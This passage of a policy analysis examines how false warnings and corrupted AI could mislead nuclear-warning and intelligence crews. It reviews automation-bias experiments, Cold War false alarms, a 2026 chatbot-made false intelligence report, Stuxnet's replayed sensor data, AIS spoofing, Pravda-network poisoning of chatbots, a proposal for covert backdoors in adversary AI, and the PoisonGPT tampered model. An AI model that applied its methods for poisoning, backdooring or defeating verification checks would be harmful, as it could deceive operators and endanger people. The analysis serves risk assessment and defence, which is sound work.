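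That figure is second-hand and therefore provisional. It also doesn't show how much the doubt mattered, because that depends on how many people would launch on a warning they thought certain. If nine in ten would, doubt restrained quite a few of them, but if only two-thirds would, it made no difference. The scenario also pushes people towards launching, because they have only minutes before the attack destroys American land-based missiles. Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews, which other researchers can use to examine how participants dealt with uncertainty.

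### Trusting an AI adviser too much or too little

A leader in the simulation has to decide whether to believe a warning. An officer lower down the chain may only have to decide whether to accept software's output about one object. Psychologists call over-trust in such software automation bias, which means accepting the output despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. Under-trust, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to accept it.

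*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the American Patriot air-defence system, together with a habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. Distrusting a machine is sometimes right, as it was when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a missile alarm in 1983, so it matters whether people can tell good advice from bad.

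Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to answer each time. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, while others read that the testing and training were still under way. Horowitz and Kahn randomly chose whether the advice was right.

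How often people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how much they know. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and those who know most have learned its limits.

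The curve shows how often people changed their minds, including when they switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't measure how often they were misled. One result suggests that knowledge of AI improved judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes prompted by AI advice were improvements for those with the least AI background, rising to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. But the top of the scale represents very few people, as only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

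People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right. An officer reading raw radar data has more grounds to disagree with the software than one who sees only its conclusion, so skills that automation makes seem redundant may help defend against tampering.

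### Officer cadets and wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted wrong decisions as well as changes of mind, and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

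When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but those appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI was right.

Under-trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 44 per cent for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that cadets were as reluctant as anyone else to follow good advice is doubtful. These percentages also seem to be shares of all the easier AI rounds, and the AI was right in only about half of those. If so, participants failed to switch in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, which is believable only if the count includes people whose first answer was already right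 and who had no reason to switch. More cadets probably started with the right answer, since they had scored 77 per cent in practice and the civilians 52 per cent. The two groups could therefore differ in trust despite their similar percentages.

The finding that cadets over-trusted AI less often than civilians is firmer, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions may have helped, but they also found that AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. They tested only for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey. The cadets took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, by which time far more people had used chatbots. They were mostly men and came from one institution instead of nine countries. Military training, selection and the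 passage of time could each explain some of the gap.

Even 8 per cent would be a high rate in a warning centre. A second officer might not help much, because officers on the same shift look at the same display and hear each other's opinions, so a convincing false track would probably mislead both. The aircraft experiments tested people one at a time, so they do not show whether discussion corrects such an error or spreads it.

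### The distance from a warning centre

A seven-second limit creates a different kind of time pressure from a warning that develops over ten minutes, with new radar data arriving and colleagues on the telephone. Participants in the aircraft task also had little to lose. The cadets' reward for taking part was worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. That caution would make real officers less gullible than survey participants, but it could also make them slower to believe a true warning.

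The advice in the aircraft experiments was right only about half the time, and there were just two possible answers, so a participant who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average. Real warning software has to be right nearly all the time or crews would stop using it, and a backdoored version would be just as reliable until the trigger appeared. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. If that holds for warning crews, a long record of good performance would make them easier to deceive. The aircraft experiments may therefore understate the danger from a well-concealed attack.

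Kahn and colleagues also tested only one form of over-trust, in which a person acts on bad advice. The other form is doing nothing because the system has raised no alarm. They acknowledge that their participants could not make this mistake, since they could change an answer only after receiving advice. The results therefore don't cover a hidden attack. Unlike someone who receives a false alarm, an officer whose screen stays blank has no alarm to question, and so may have no particular reason to telephone a radar crew.

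### Ways to improve judgement

Warning people that AI makes mistakes probably isn't enough, because they need to doubt it at the right moment. Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. This mixture of interest and caution was associated with fewer errors, though nobody has shown that it caused the reduction.

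Changing how people work with the software may do more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective designs made users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations from the system could backfire if they were too simple or too demanding, especially for people who knew little about AI. For independent verification, a warning centre might ask an officer to record a judgement from the raw data before seeing the software's conclusion. This takes time, and it fails if an attacker has also altered the raw data.

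Another approach is to tell users how well a system has been tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested, while the comparison group of young civilians barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because chance determined whether either was right. The cadets could not have known that, and it was sensible for them to believe the label. An officer would have the same good reason to believe a warning system's certificate, even if an attacker had altered the system after the tests or planted a backdoor that the tests missed.

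## False warnings that happened without an attacker

Warning crews have also faced false alarms outside the laboratory. Four well-known ones began with a software test in 1979, a broken chip in 1980, sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995. In 2026 a chatbot's mistake set off a different kind of alert. As far as anyone knows, no attacker was involved in any of these incidents. But they gave false or misleading information to trained people with real forces to command, which no experiment can do.

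### A simulated attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. The centres were NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, about ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's flying command post took off without him.

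The alert lasted about six minutes. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none had detected a launch. The attack shown on the screens was a test scenario.

Accounts conflict on how the scenario got into the live warning system. Early press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. Later official explanations said simulated data from a software test had passed into the live system, and investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined the episode in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981) and criticised years of poor management of NORAD's computers. NORAD had been testing software on equipment connected to the live system, and the Air Force later set up a separate test centre.

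A similar mistake had happened 17 years earlier, on 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile attack on Florida from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a real missile was on its way, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter about the danger of the 1979 alert. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

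### A faulty chip

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. When SAC officers called NORAD, they learned that its screens showed nothing and its sensors had reported no launches. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too. In Hawaii, the flying command post for American forces in the Pacific took off.

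Officers dismissed the warning within minutes, largely because the number of missiles kept changing and different command centres were seeing different attacks at the same time.

The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was keeping the equipment in the same configuration to find it, and bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in a device that sent messages to the other command centres. NORAD continuously tested the lines to those centres with messages in the same form as a real warning, but with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip had been replacing some of the zeros with twos. The computer scientist Alan Borning pointed out in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that the messages lacked the error checks that commercial networks of the time routinely used.

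The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that during one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told at three in the morning that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in another call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Writers often date this story to November 1979, but that alert came in mid-morning in Washington, so June 1980 is more likely.

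### Sunlight on clouds

The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, then had to wait about 15 minutes for ground radars to show whether he was right.

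Later analysis attributed the error to sunlight reflected from high clouds at an angle that occurs around the autumn equinox. The software had classified the reflections as heat from rocket engines.

Petrov gave several reasons for judging the warning false in interviews over the years. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he thought the satellite system was too new to trust, and colleagues watching its optical picture could see no launch. He was also an engineer who helped maintain the system and only occasionally stood watch, so he knew its weaknesses better than most duty officers would have.

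This alarm is much less documented than the American ones. No official Soviet inquiry is public, and the account comes mainly from Petrov and a retired general who had commanded the missile-defence forces. David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for the Washington Post and retold the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes an alert that travelled automatically to higher headquarters while Petrov was still deciding. The Russian mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that one officer could neither have started nor prevented a nuclear war, since any decision needed confirmation from several sources. These accounts can both be true, because Petrov could not launch missiles himself, but a confirmed warning from him would have left his superiors with less reason to wait.

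### A research rocket

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a four-stage rocket launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket rose very fast, shed its stages and resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long feared that an attack might begin with a single warhead exploding high overhead to blind their radars, so one missile was not obviously harmless.

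The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers concluded after about eight minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch. Norway had notified Russia and other countries of the launch weeks in advance, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews.

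Analysts disagree about how dangerous this was. It is often called the closest Russia has come to a nuclear launch since the Cold War. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms-control negotiator, argued in a 1997 memo, *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, that the command system had worked much as it should and that the danger was exaggerated. Yeltsin was losing support over the war in Chechnya and may have had political reasons to dramatise the event. The Russian records that could settle the question are still secret.

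### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The fifth case concerns an intelligence report rather than a missile warning. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report had circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear-weapons programme.

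An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

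The military moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

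This account depends entirely on four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. All four said that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described the boarding teams and two the aircraft. The Pentagon did not comment to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Many news outlets repeated the story within a day, but they all relied on CNN, so their coverage does not independently confirm it.

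Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter cites press reports and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination, the usual term for a confident false statement by a language model. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the reported failures.

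CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the weapons components or misread something with both civilian and military uses. It's also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the difference may be small, since most internal tools are "just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

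There is no sign in the published accounts that anyone tampered with the model or its sources, and the error did not come close to causing a nuclear launch. It is still the closest known parallel to the danger of corrupted AI in an intelligence system, because a language model's false conclusion led one nuclear-armed state to move forces towards another's ship.

### How the report gained authority

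An analyst reading a chatbot's answer at least knows that it came from a chatbot, but the commanders received a report that The Maritime Executive describes as "formatted like any other", and they treated it as accurate. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says that military decision-makers are used to treating this kind of document as reliable. They had good reason to, because a standard report normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence. This report had the standard format even though nobody had done that work properly.

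Using AI to write the report may also have removed a check, because software can rewrite a conclusion in official style without having to find the evidence for it. An analyst who has to set out that evidence in their own words might notice that there isn't enough.

Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust these tools too readily. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account that follows CNN's closely, also describes veteran officials who broadly support military AI but think it has pressured analysts to produce reports faster. One source said such hallucinations were not isolated in the intelligence community. No public figures exist for how often they occur or how many reach a finished report.

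In the Cold War alarms, too, false information was taken seriously because it looked like a real warning. In 1979, the test data appeared on the same screens and in the same symbols as a real attack would have. In 1980, the routine test messages had the same form as a warning, so a broken chip needed to change only a digit to produce one. Shanahan expects AI in and around nuclear command to create false confidence in the information leaders use to understand events. The ship report suggests one way this could happen, because each person who passes on a tidy document may assume that someone earlier has checked it.

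### Could an opponent have passed the same checks?

People caught all five errors, but they relied on different evidence, and some of it would have been much easier to falsify.

| Case | What exposed the error | What an opponent would have needed to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Direct contact with satellite and radar sites | Corrupt the data at those sites too, or block or imitate their replies |
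| June 1980 | Changing numbers and conflicting screens | Send every command centre the same plausible attack |
| September 1983 | Too few missiles, an officer's distrust of a new system, and later silence from the radars | Show a larger attack, and deceive the radars as well |
| January 1995 | The rocket's path | Falsify the radar track, or launch a real rocket on a threatening path |
| Spring 2026 | A closer look at the intelligence behind the report | Plant false evidence in that intelligence |

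Direct contact with the sensor sites was the strongest check. The false attack of 1979 existed only in the central computers, and the people at the radars were looking at their own data. An intruder would have had to tamper with data in many places at once to defeat this check. Modernisation could weaken it if the sites relied on the same AI model as headquarters, because a crew reading that model's output over the telephone would repeat its error.

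The check that worked in June 1980 would be much less effective against an attacker. The chip's errors were not designed to deceive anyone, and officers recognised them as nonsense. An attacker would choose one believable number and send it everywhere. The 1979 test scenario was closer to a deliberate fake, since its designers had meant it to look like a real attack and it appeared on all the screens at once.

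Error checks of the kind Borning recommended also protect better against accidents than against attacks. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a message so that the receiving computer can repeat the calculation and detect changes. With a 16-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. An intruder who can rewrite the message can usually recalculate the checksum too, so the false message passes. A digital signature would prevent this unless the intruder also controlled the computer that signs the messages.

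Petrov was right that five missiles made an odd first strike, but an opponent who knew how officers thought could have faked 500. The radars would still have contradicted the satellites, but only after a frightening quarter of an hour. If an enemy really had fired five missiles at Soviet command posts, an officer who expected hundreds might also have dismissed a true warning. An enemy who knows any rule of thumb that officers use to reject false alarms could design a real attack to look like one.

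In the 1995 alert, the radar accurately tracked a real rocket, but the launch notice was missing. Deleting such a notice might be much easier for an adversary than forging a radar track, because notices pass through foreign ministries and ordinary offices. An adversary could also send a false notice so that crews expect a harmless research rocket when a missile is coming. Discussions of AI and nuclear warning rarely mention these notices, but software that compares radar tracks with a list of expected launches would depend on them.

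In the ship case, officials seem to have found a mismatch between the report and the intelligence it was based on. If an adversary had planted shipping records and web pages that supported the false claim, the same check might have appeared to confirm it. The classified intercepts would have been harder to fake, though a state that knows its communications are being monitored can stage a conversation. A third country that wanted a clash between the United States and China would have had a motive to attempt this kind of deception.

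None of the published accounts explains why officials took a closer look when they did. The system was safer than the story implies if a routine review before any boarding would always have caught the mistake, and luckier if the discovery depended on one sceptical officer happening to ask a question. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that different parts of the government use different tools and rules, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. The officials also had time to reread the sources before boarding the ship, far more than the ten minutes a president might have to respond to a missile warning.

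The senators' letter also cites press reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated map data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. Genuine data can mislead when it is old. An adversary might cause the same kind of error just by blocking updates, and every record would still pass a test for forgery.

### Gaps in the record

These cases are not a representative sample of false alarms. In October 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the American system had produced 147 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks, or about one every four days. Crews resolved nearly all of them at a low level. No comparable public count exists for the Soviet Union in those years, or for China, India or Pakistan at any time.

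Governments also keep such events secret for a long time. Sagan's account of the 1962 radar error appeared three decades later, and Petrov's alarm became public only in the 1990s. The ship story leaked within months, but perhaps more because people are now arguing over military AI than because officials have become more open. Any list of false warnings would also omit errors that commanders never discovered or quietly corrected.

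A second problem is survivorship, the bias that comes from studying only the cases that ended well. None of the four missile alarms led to war. If the chance of disaster had been the same each time, and is called $q$, the chance of surviving all four would be

$$(1-q)^4$$

This stays above 5 per cent until $q$ reaches about 0.53. By the usual statistical standard, then, four harmless endings are compatible with a chance of disaster on each occasion anywhere from zero to roughly one half. Counting all 147 American alarms would lower the upper limit to about 2 per cent, but most of those alarms never came close to reaching anyone who could order a launch, so they are weak evidence of what a frightened leader would do.

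Even these limits may be too generous. If one of the alarms had led to a large nuclear war, there might be no historians, archives or auditors to describe it. Anyone able to study the record will therefore tend to find that every alarm ended safely, however dangerous the alarms were. The safe outcomes are weak evidence that the danger was low, though this doesn't mean it was high. The details of how close each alarm came to causing a war are more useful than the outcome.

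Accounts of these false warnings can be distorted. A story about one calm officer who saved the world is easier to remember than one about a procedure that worked. Petrov described his thoughts from memory years later. The Americans who investigated the 1979 and 1980 alerts left much better records, but they also had an interest in defending the system or criticising a budget.

The hardest step is inferring from these accidents how an attack would unfold. An attacker can choose to cause a false warning during a crisis, whereas a random fault is equally likely at any time. The 1979 alert came when few people in Washington expected a Soviet strike, which made it easier to doubt. Faults also tend to recur, as the chip failure did after three days, which lets engineers find them. An attacker who has succeeded once has good reason not to try again, and one who has failed can read the published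 inquiries and prepare for the same checks before the next attempt.

An accident can cause a false warning without anyone breaking into the warning system. To reproduce the 1979 display on purpose, an attacker would have had to break into some of the best-guarded computers in the world and risk a retaliatory strike if the fake was believed.

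## Deliberate tampering by states and other groups

At least one government has broken into a guarded system and falsified the readings its operators saw, using Stuxnet, a sabotage program that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Other cases are closer to military warning or to AI, but the evidence for them is weaker.

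### Stuxnet's false readings

Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges that often broke. To keep the plant running, its engineers built a protection system that isolated failing machines and released excess gas pressure. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how an early version of Stuxnet took over that system's controllers. The program recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor signals, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The false signals reached both the operators' screens and the automatic alarms, so neither the operators nor the software detected the rising pressure.

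Symantec, a security company that also analysed the code, found that the program waited about 30 days for the plant to reach steady operation before attacking. The program also stopped operators from changing the valves during an attack. One stage could last up to two hours, long enough to repeat a 21-second loop more than 340 times.

Langner found this replay trick only in the early version of Stuxnet, though popular accounts often attribute it to the whole campaign. A later version, which attacked the centrifuges' speed, suspended the plant's control code instead, so any display that read speeds from the controller would have kept showing the last normal values. Langner thinks staff could have heard the attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because 164 centrifuges were slowing from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then speeding up again.

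Neither Langner nor Symantec could establish whether the early version damaged anything. The best evidence of damage is from later. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem that affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. By then the attackers had switched to the speed attack, and officials close to the international inspectors said 10 per cent of the machines could fail each year anyway. Stuxnet is therefore strong evidence that a state built a tool to deceive operators with false readings, but weak evidence that the deception worked.

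The attackers needed very detailed knowledge of the plant. According to Langner, the early version was so closely fitted to its target that a change in the number of centrifuges per group would have made it useless. An attacker would need similarly detailed knowledge of a missile-warning system. Strict controls on changes to such a system also keep it stable, which would help an attacker who had already studied it. Frequent updates might break the attacker's tool, but they would also create new chances to tamper with the system.

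Replaying data from a quiet period is also easier than inventing a missile attack. An intruder could hide a launch by replaying real recordings that show no missiles, although aircraft and satellites reappearing in a loop might reveal the deception. Stuxnet is a precedent for this kind of replay. To fabricate a launch, an intruder would have to create tracks that stayed believable for ten minutes or more.

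### The Syrian radars

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syria's air defences did not stop them. One widely repeated explanation, for which the evidence is thin, is that Israel hacked the radar network and fed it a false picture. If that happened, it would be the closest known precedent for corrupting a military warning system.

ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) attributed the raid's success to technology like Suter, an American system for entering enemy communication networks from the air. Its unnamed sources, retired officers and people in the American aerospace industry, said Suter let users see what enemy sensors detected and send in false targets. They were describing what the American system could do, and the report acknowledged that outsiders didn't know which methods Israel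 had combined. Some of the officials also complained that the Pentagon was too slow to adopt cyberwarfare, which gave them a reason to emphasize its success.

*Israel's Cyber Shot at Syria* (2007), a post on Military.com, quotes at length a later account that American intelligence analysts gave to the magazine Aviation Week. The analysts described brute-force jamming, precision bombing of a radar site near the Turkish border, and break-ins through computer links. They said the entire Syrian radar system "went off the air" almost immediately.

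Radar crews whose screens go dead know they have lost their radar and can raise the alarm, but crews shown a falsely empty sky have no reason to. Later accounts of Operation Orchard often conflate the two situations. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-affiliated centre, reports both that the attack temporarily crashed the network and that Suter's operators insert phantom targets. It cites a 2008 trade article for the phantom targets.

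An early sceptic, the security-analysis site OODA Loop (2007), called the media reports oversimplified and possibly overstated. It argued that an air-defence network is a mix of different hardware and software that would take a skilled attacker a long time to study, and that taking it over would be very hard to automate. It still thought hackers with enough time could probably hijack individual radar stations. Israel officially claimed the raid in 2018, but no publicly available code or Syrian record shows that false data appeared on a Syrian screen. Jamming and bombs could explain most of what happened.

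### Warships in the wrong place

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Websites plot these messages on public maps, although the messages carry no proof of who sent them. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the conservation groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, identified false AIS tracks for roughly a hundred warships, most of them European. Satellite images of some reported positions showed no ships there.

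On the night of 18 June 2021, public maps showed false tracks of the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but live webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. Five days later, Defender did sail past Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots, which Britain denied.

The evidence that these tracks were false is strong, but nobody has publicly proved who made them or why. It is also unclear whether someone transmitted them by radio or inserted them into the websites' data feeds. Navies know where their own ships are, so the fakes were more likely to mislead journalists, other governments and software that gathers public data. A program that used AIS to count NATO warships near Sevastopol would have counted two that were not there, even if nobody had tampered with the program itself. A webcam exposed the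 fake because it did not depend on AIS data.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

The closest known case involving AI is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat, which pose as news outlets. Hershkovitz reports more than 180 of these sites, and more than 1,900 links to them across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Nearly four-fifths of the links were in the Russian edition (922) and the Ukrainian edition (580). Edits that relied on such sources described Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an "internal conflict", exaggerated Ukrainian casualties and quoted experts from fake think tanks.

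In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether this material had reached chatbots by asking ten of them about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) said that contamination had turned the chatbots into unwitting conduits for Russian propaganda.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found that chatbots repeated disinformation much less often than NewsGuard had found, in a study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5 per cent of 416 answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 per cent. The difference is partly due to the questions. NewsGuard began with claims it knew the Pravda network had published, and many of its prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked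 for help spreading it.

The two groups also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mostly drew on Pravda sites when better sources were scarce, a situation researchers call a data void. On that view, a chatbot searching the web on an obscure subject finds little except propaganda and uses it, but nobody has corrupted the model itself. Hershkovitz, by contrast, writes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". His main evidence is the number of planted links and the failure of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to warn users about the network's content, but neither shows what was in the training data or whether it changed a model.

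The data-void explanation fits the public evidence better, since neither audit could inspect training data. It also fits the pretraining experiments, in which most of a planted preference faded after fine-tuning. But data voids are still a concern for intelligence work, because few reliable public sources exist on subjects like a remote missile base or a minor border incident. An adversary could publish false material on them without tampering with the model itself.

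There is some evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, said in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", which shows that someone in Russian propaganda circles had the idea. But he is not known to run the Pravda network, and the network could also have been built to attract human readers and search engines.

| Case | What someone falsified | Who did it | Evidence for the tampering | Evidence for its effect |
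|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, early version | Sensor readings at an enrichment plant | Probably the United States and Israel | Strong, because analysts have the code | Weak |
| Syria, 2007 | Possibly the radar picture | Israel, which acknowledges the raid | Weak, from unnamed officials | The aircraft got through, but perhaps because of jamming and bombs |
| Warship tracks, 2020–21 | Positions on public maps | Unknown | Strong, from satellite images and webcams | None public |
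| Pravda network | News sites and Wikipedia sources | A pro-Russian network | Strong | Disputed, with repetition rates from 5 to about 33 per cent |

### What militaries write about attacking AI

Military writing on AI sabotage includes formal doctrine, research and personal proposals. None of these shows that a state has carried out an operation.

The most explicit American proposal is *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay in Articles of War by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer. Conti wants the United States to secretly poison adversaries' military AI in peacetime under covert-action law, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. He suggests training drones' recognition software to misidentify American vehicles, and his list of legitimate targets includes command-and-control systems. The essay does not discuss nuclear weapons, so it neither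 proposes nor rules out an attack on nuclear warning systems.

Conti thinks the surest method would be to recruit an AI engineer who works for the adversary, but that this would also be the hardest and riskiest. Failing that, he favours backdoors and small distortions added over a long period. He cautions that corrupted examples "may statistically increase" the chance of an error but would not guarantee one.

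Conti also sees an adversary's distrust of its own AI as a benefit, because commanders would hesitate and fall back on slower human decisions. That could help the attacker in an ordinary battle, but in nuclear warning it could lead officers to dismiss a true alarm. Conti accepts that other states could do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly vulnerable because its armed forces rely on open, commercial and foreign data.

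The essay is a personal view and, according to the forum's notice, does not represent the US military's position. It shows that an officer can argue openly for this kind of operation, but not that any government has approved one.

Chinese doctrine concerns information systems more broadly. Jeffrey Engstrom's *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a RAND study of Chinese military writing, describes a theory of victory in which forces paralyse an opponent's whole system of operations, partly by degrading the flow of information inside it. Corrupting AI would fit that theory, and Chinese military commentators have discussed "counter-AI" operations against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Military writers in many countries discuss weapons that nobody has built, so this commentary is evidence of interest but not of capability.

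Russian theorists have an older idea called reflexive control, which means giving an opponent prepared information so that he chooses, apparently freely, what you want him to choose. In a 2004 article, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, Timothy Thomas, an American specialist on the Russian military, traced the idea to Soviet research. Feeding false intelligence to an AI system would be a natural use of it. But reliable public evidence of a Russian military doctrine for poisoning AI is lacking, and the Pravda network, a propaganda operation, may or may not follow one.

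Attackers may have good reason to act long before a crisis. Samuel White, a legal scholar in Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that data poisoning and attacks on a model's algorithm happen mainly in peacetime. He also warns that poisoned data seldom stays inside one military system, because civilian and military organisations share and reuse datasets.

Mixing data sources makes an unintended attack on nuclear warning more plausible than the doctrine alone would suggest. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that military decision-support systems work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to combine secret sensor and intelligence reports with commercial and public material. Data corrupted only to fool a targeting system could therefore also reach the analysts who judge whether an opponent is preparing its nuclear forces.

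### What non-state groups can reach

Groups without state backing can reach public data with few resources. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately fed racist and inflammatory messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Hershkovitz writes that Tay began producing offensive posts, including Holocaust denial, within 16 hours, and Microsoft shut it down. The attack required an internet connection and some coordination. It also depended on Tay learning directly from strangers in real time, an unusual feature that no sensibly designed military system would have.

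Buying expired web domains is a subtler method. In 2023, researchers showed that public datasets were open to poisoning and estimated that about $60 would buy control of 0.01 per cent of one, or 40,000 pictures in a dataset of 400 million. Hershkovitz lists this among "real-world" poisoning cases, but the researchers demonstrated what an attacker could have afforded, not damage to a working model.

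Public model repositories give outsiders another way to tamper with AI systems. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the risk with PoisonGPT, an open language model that it altered to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon and then uploaded under a name closely resembling the original developer's. A defence contractor in a hurry could download a malicious model disguised in the same way, though agencies that verify a model's origin should notice the misspelled name.

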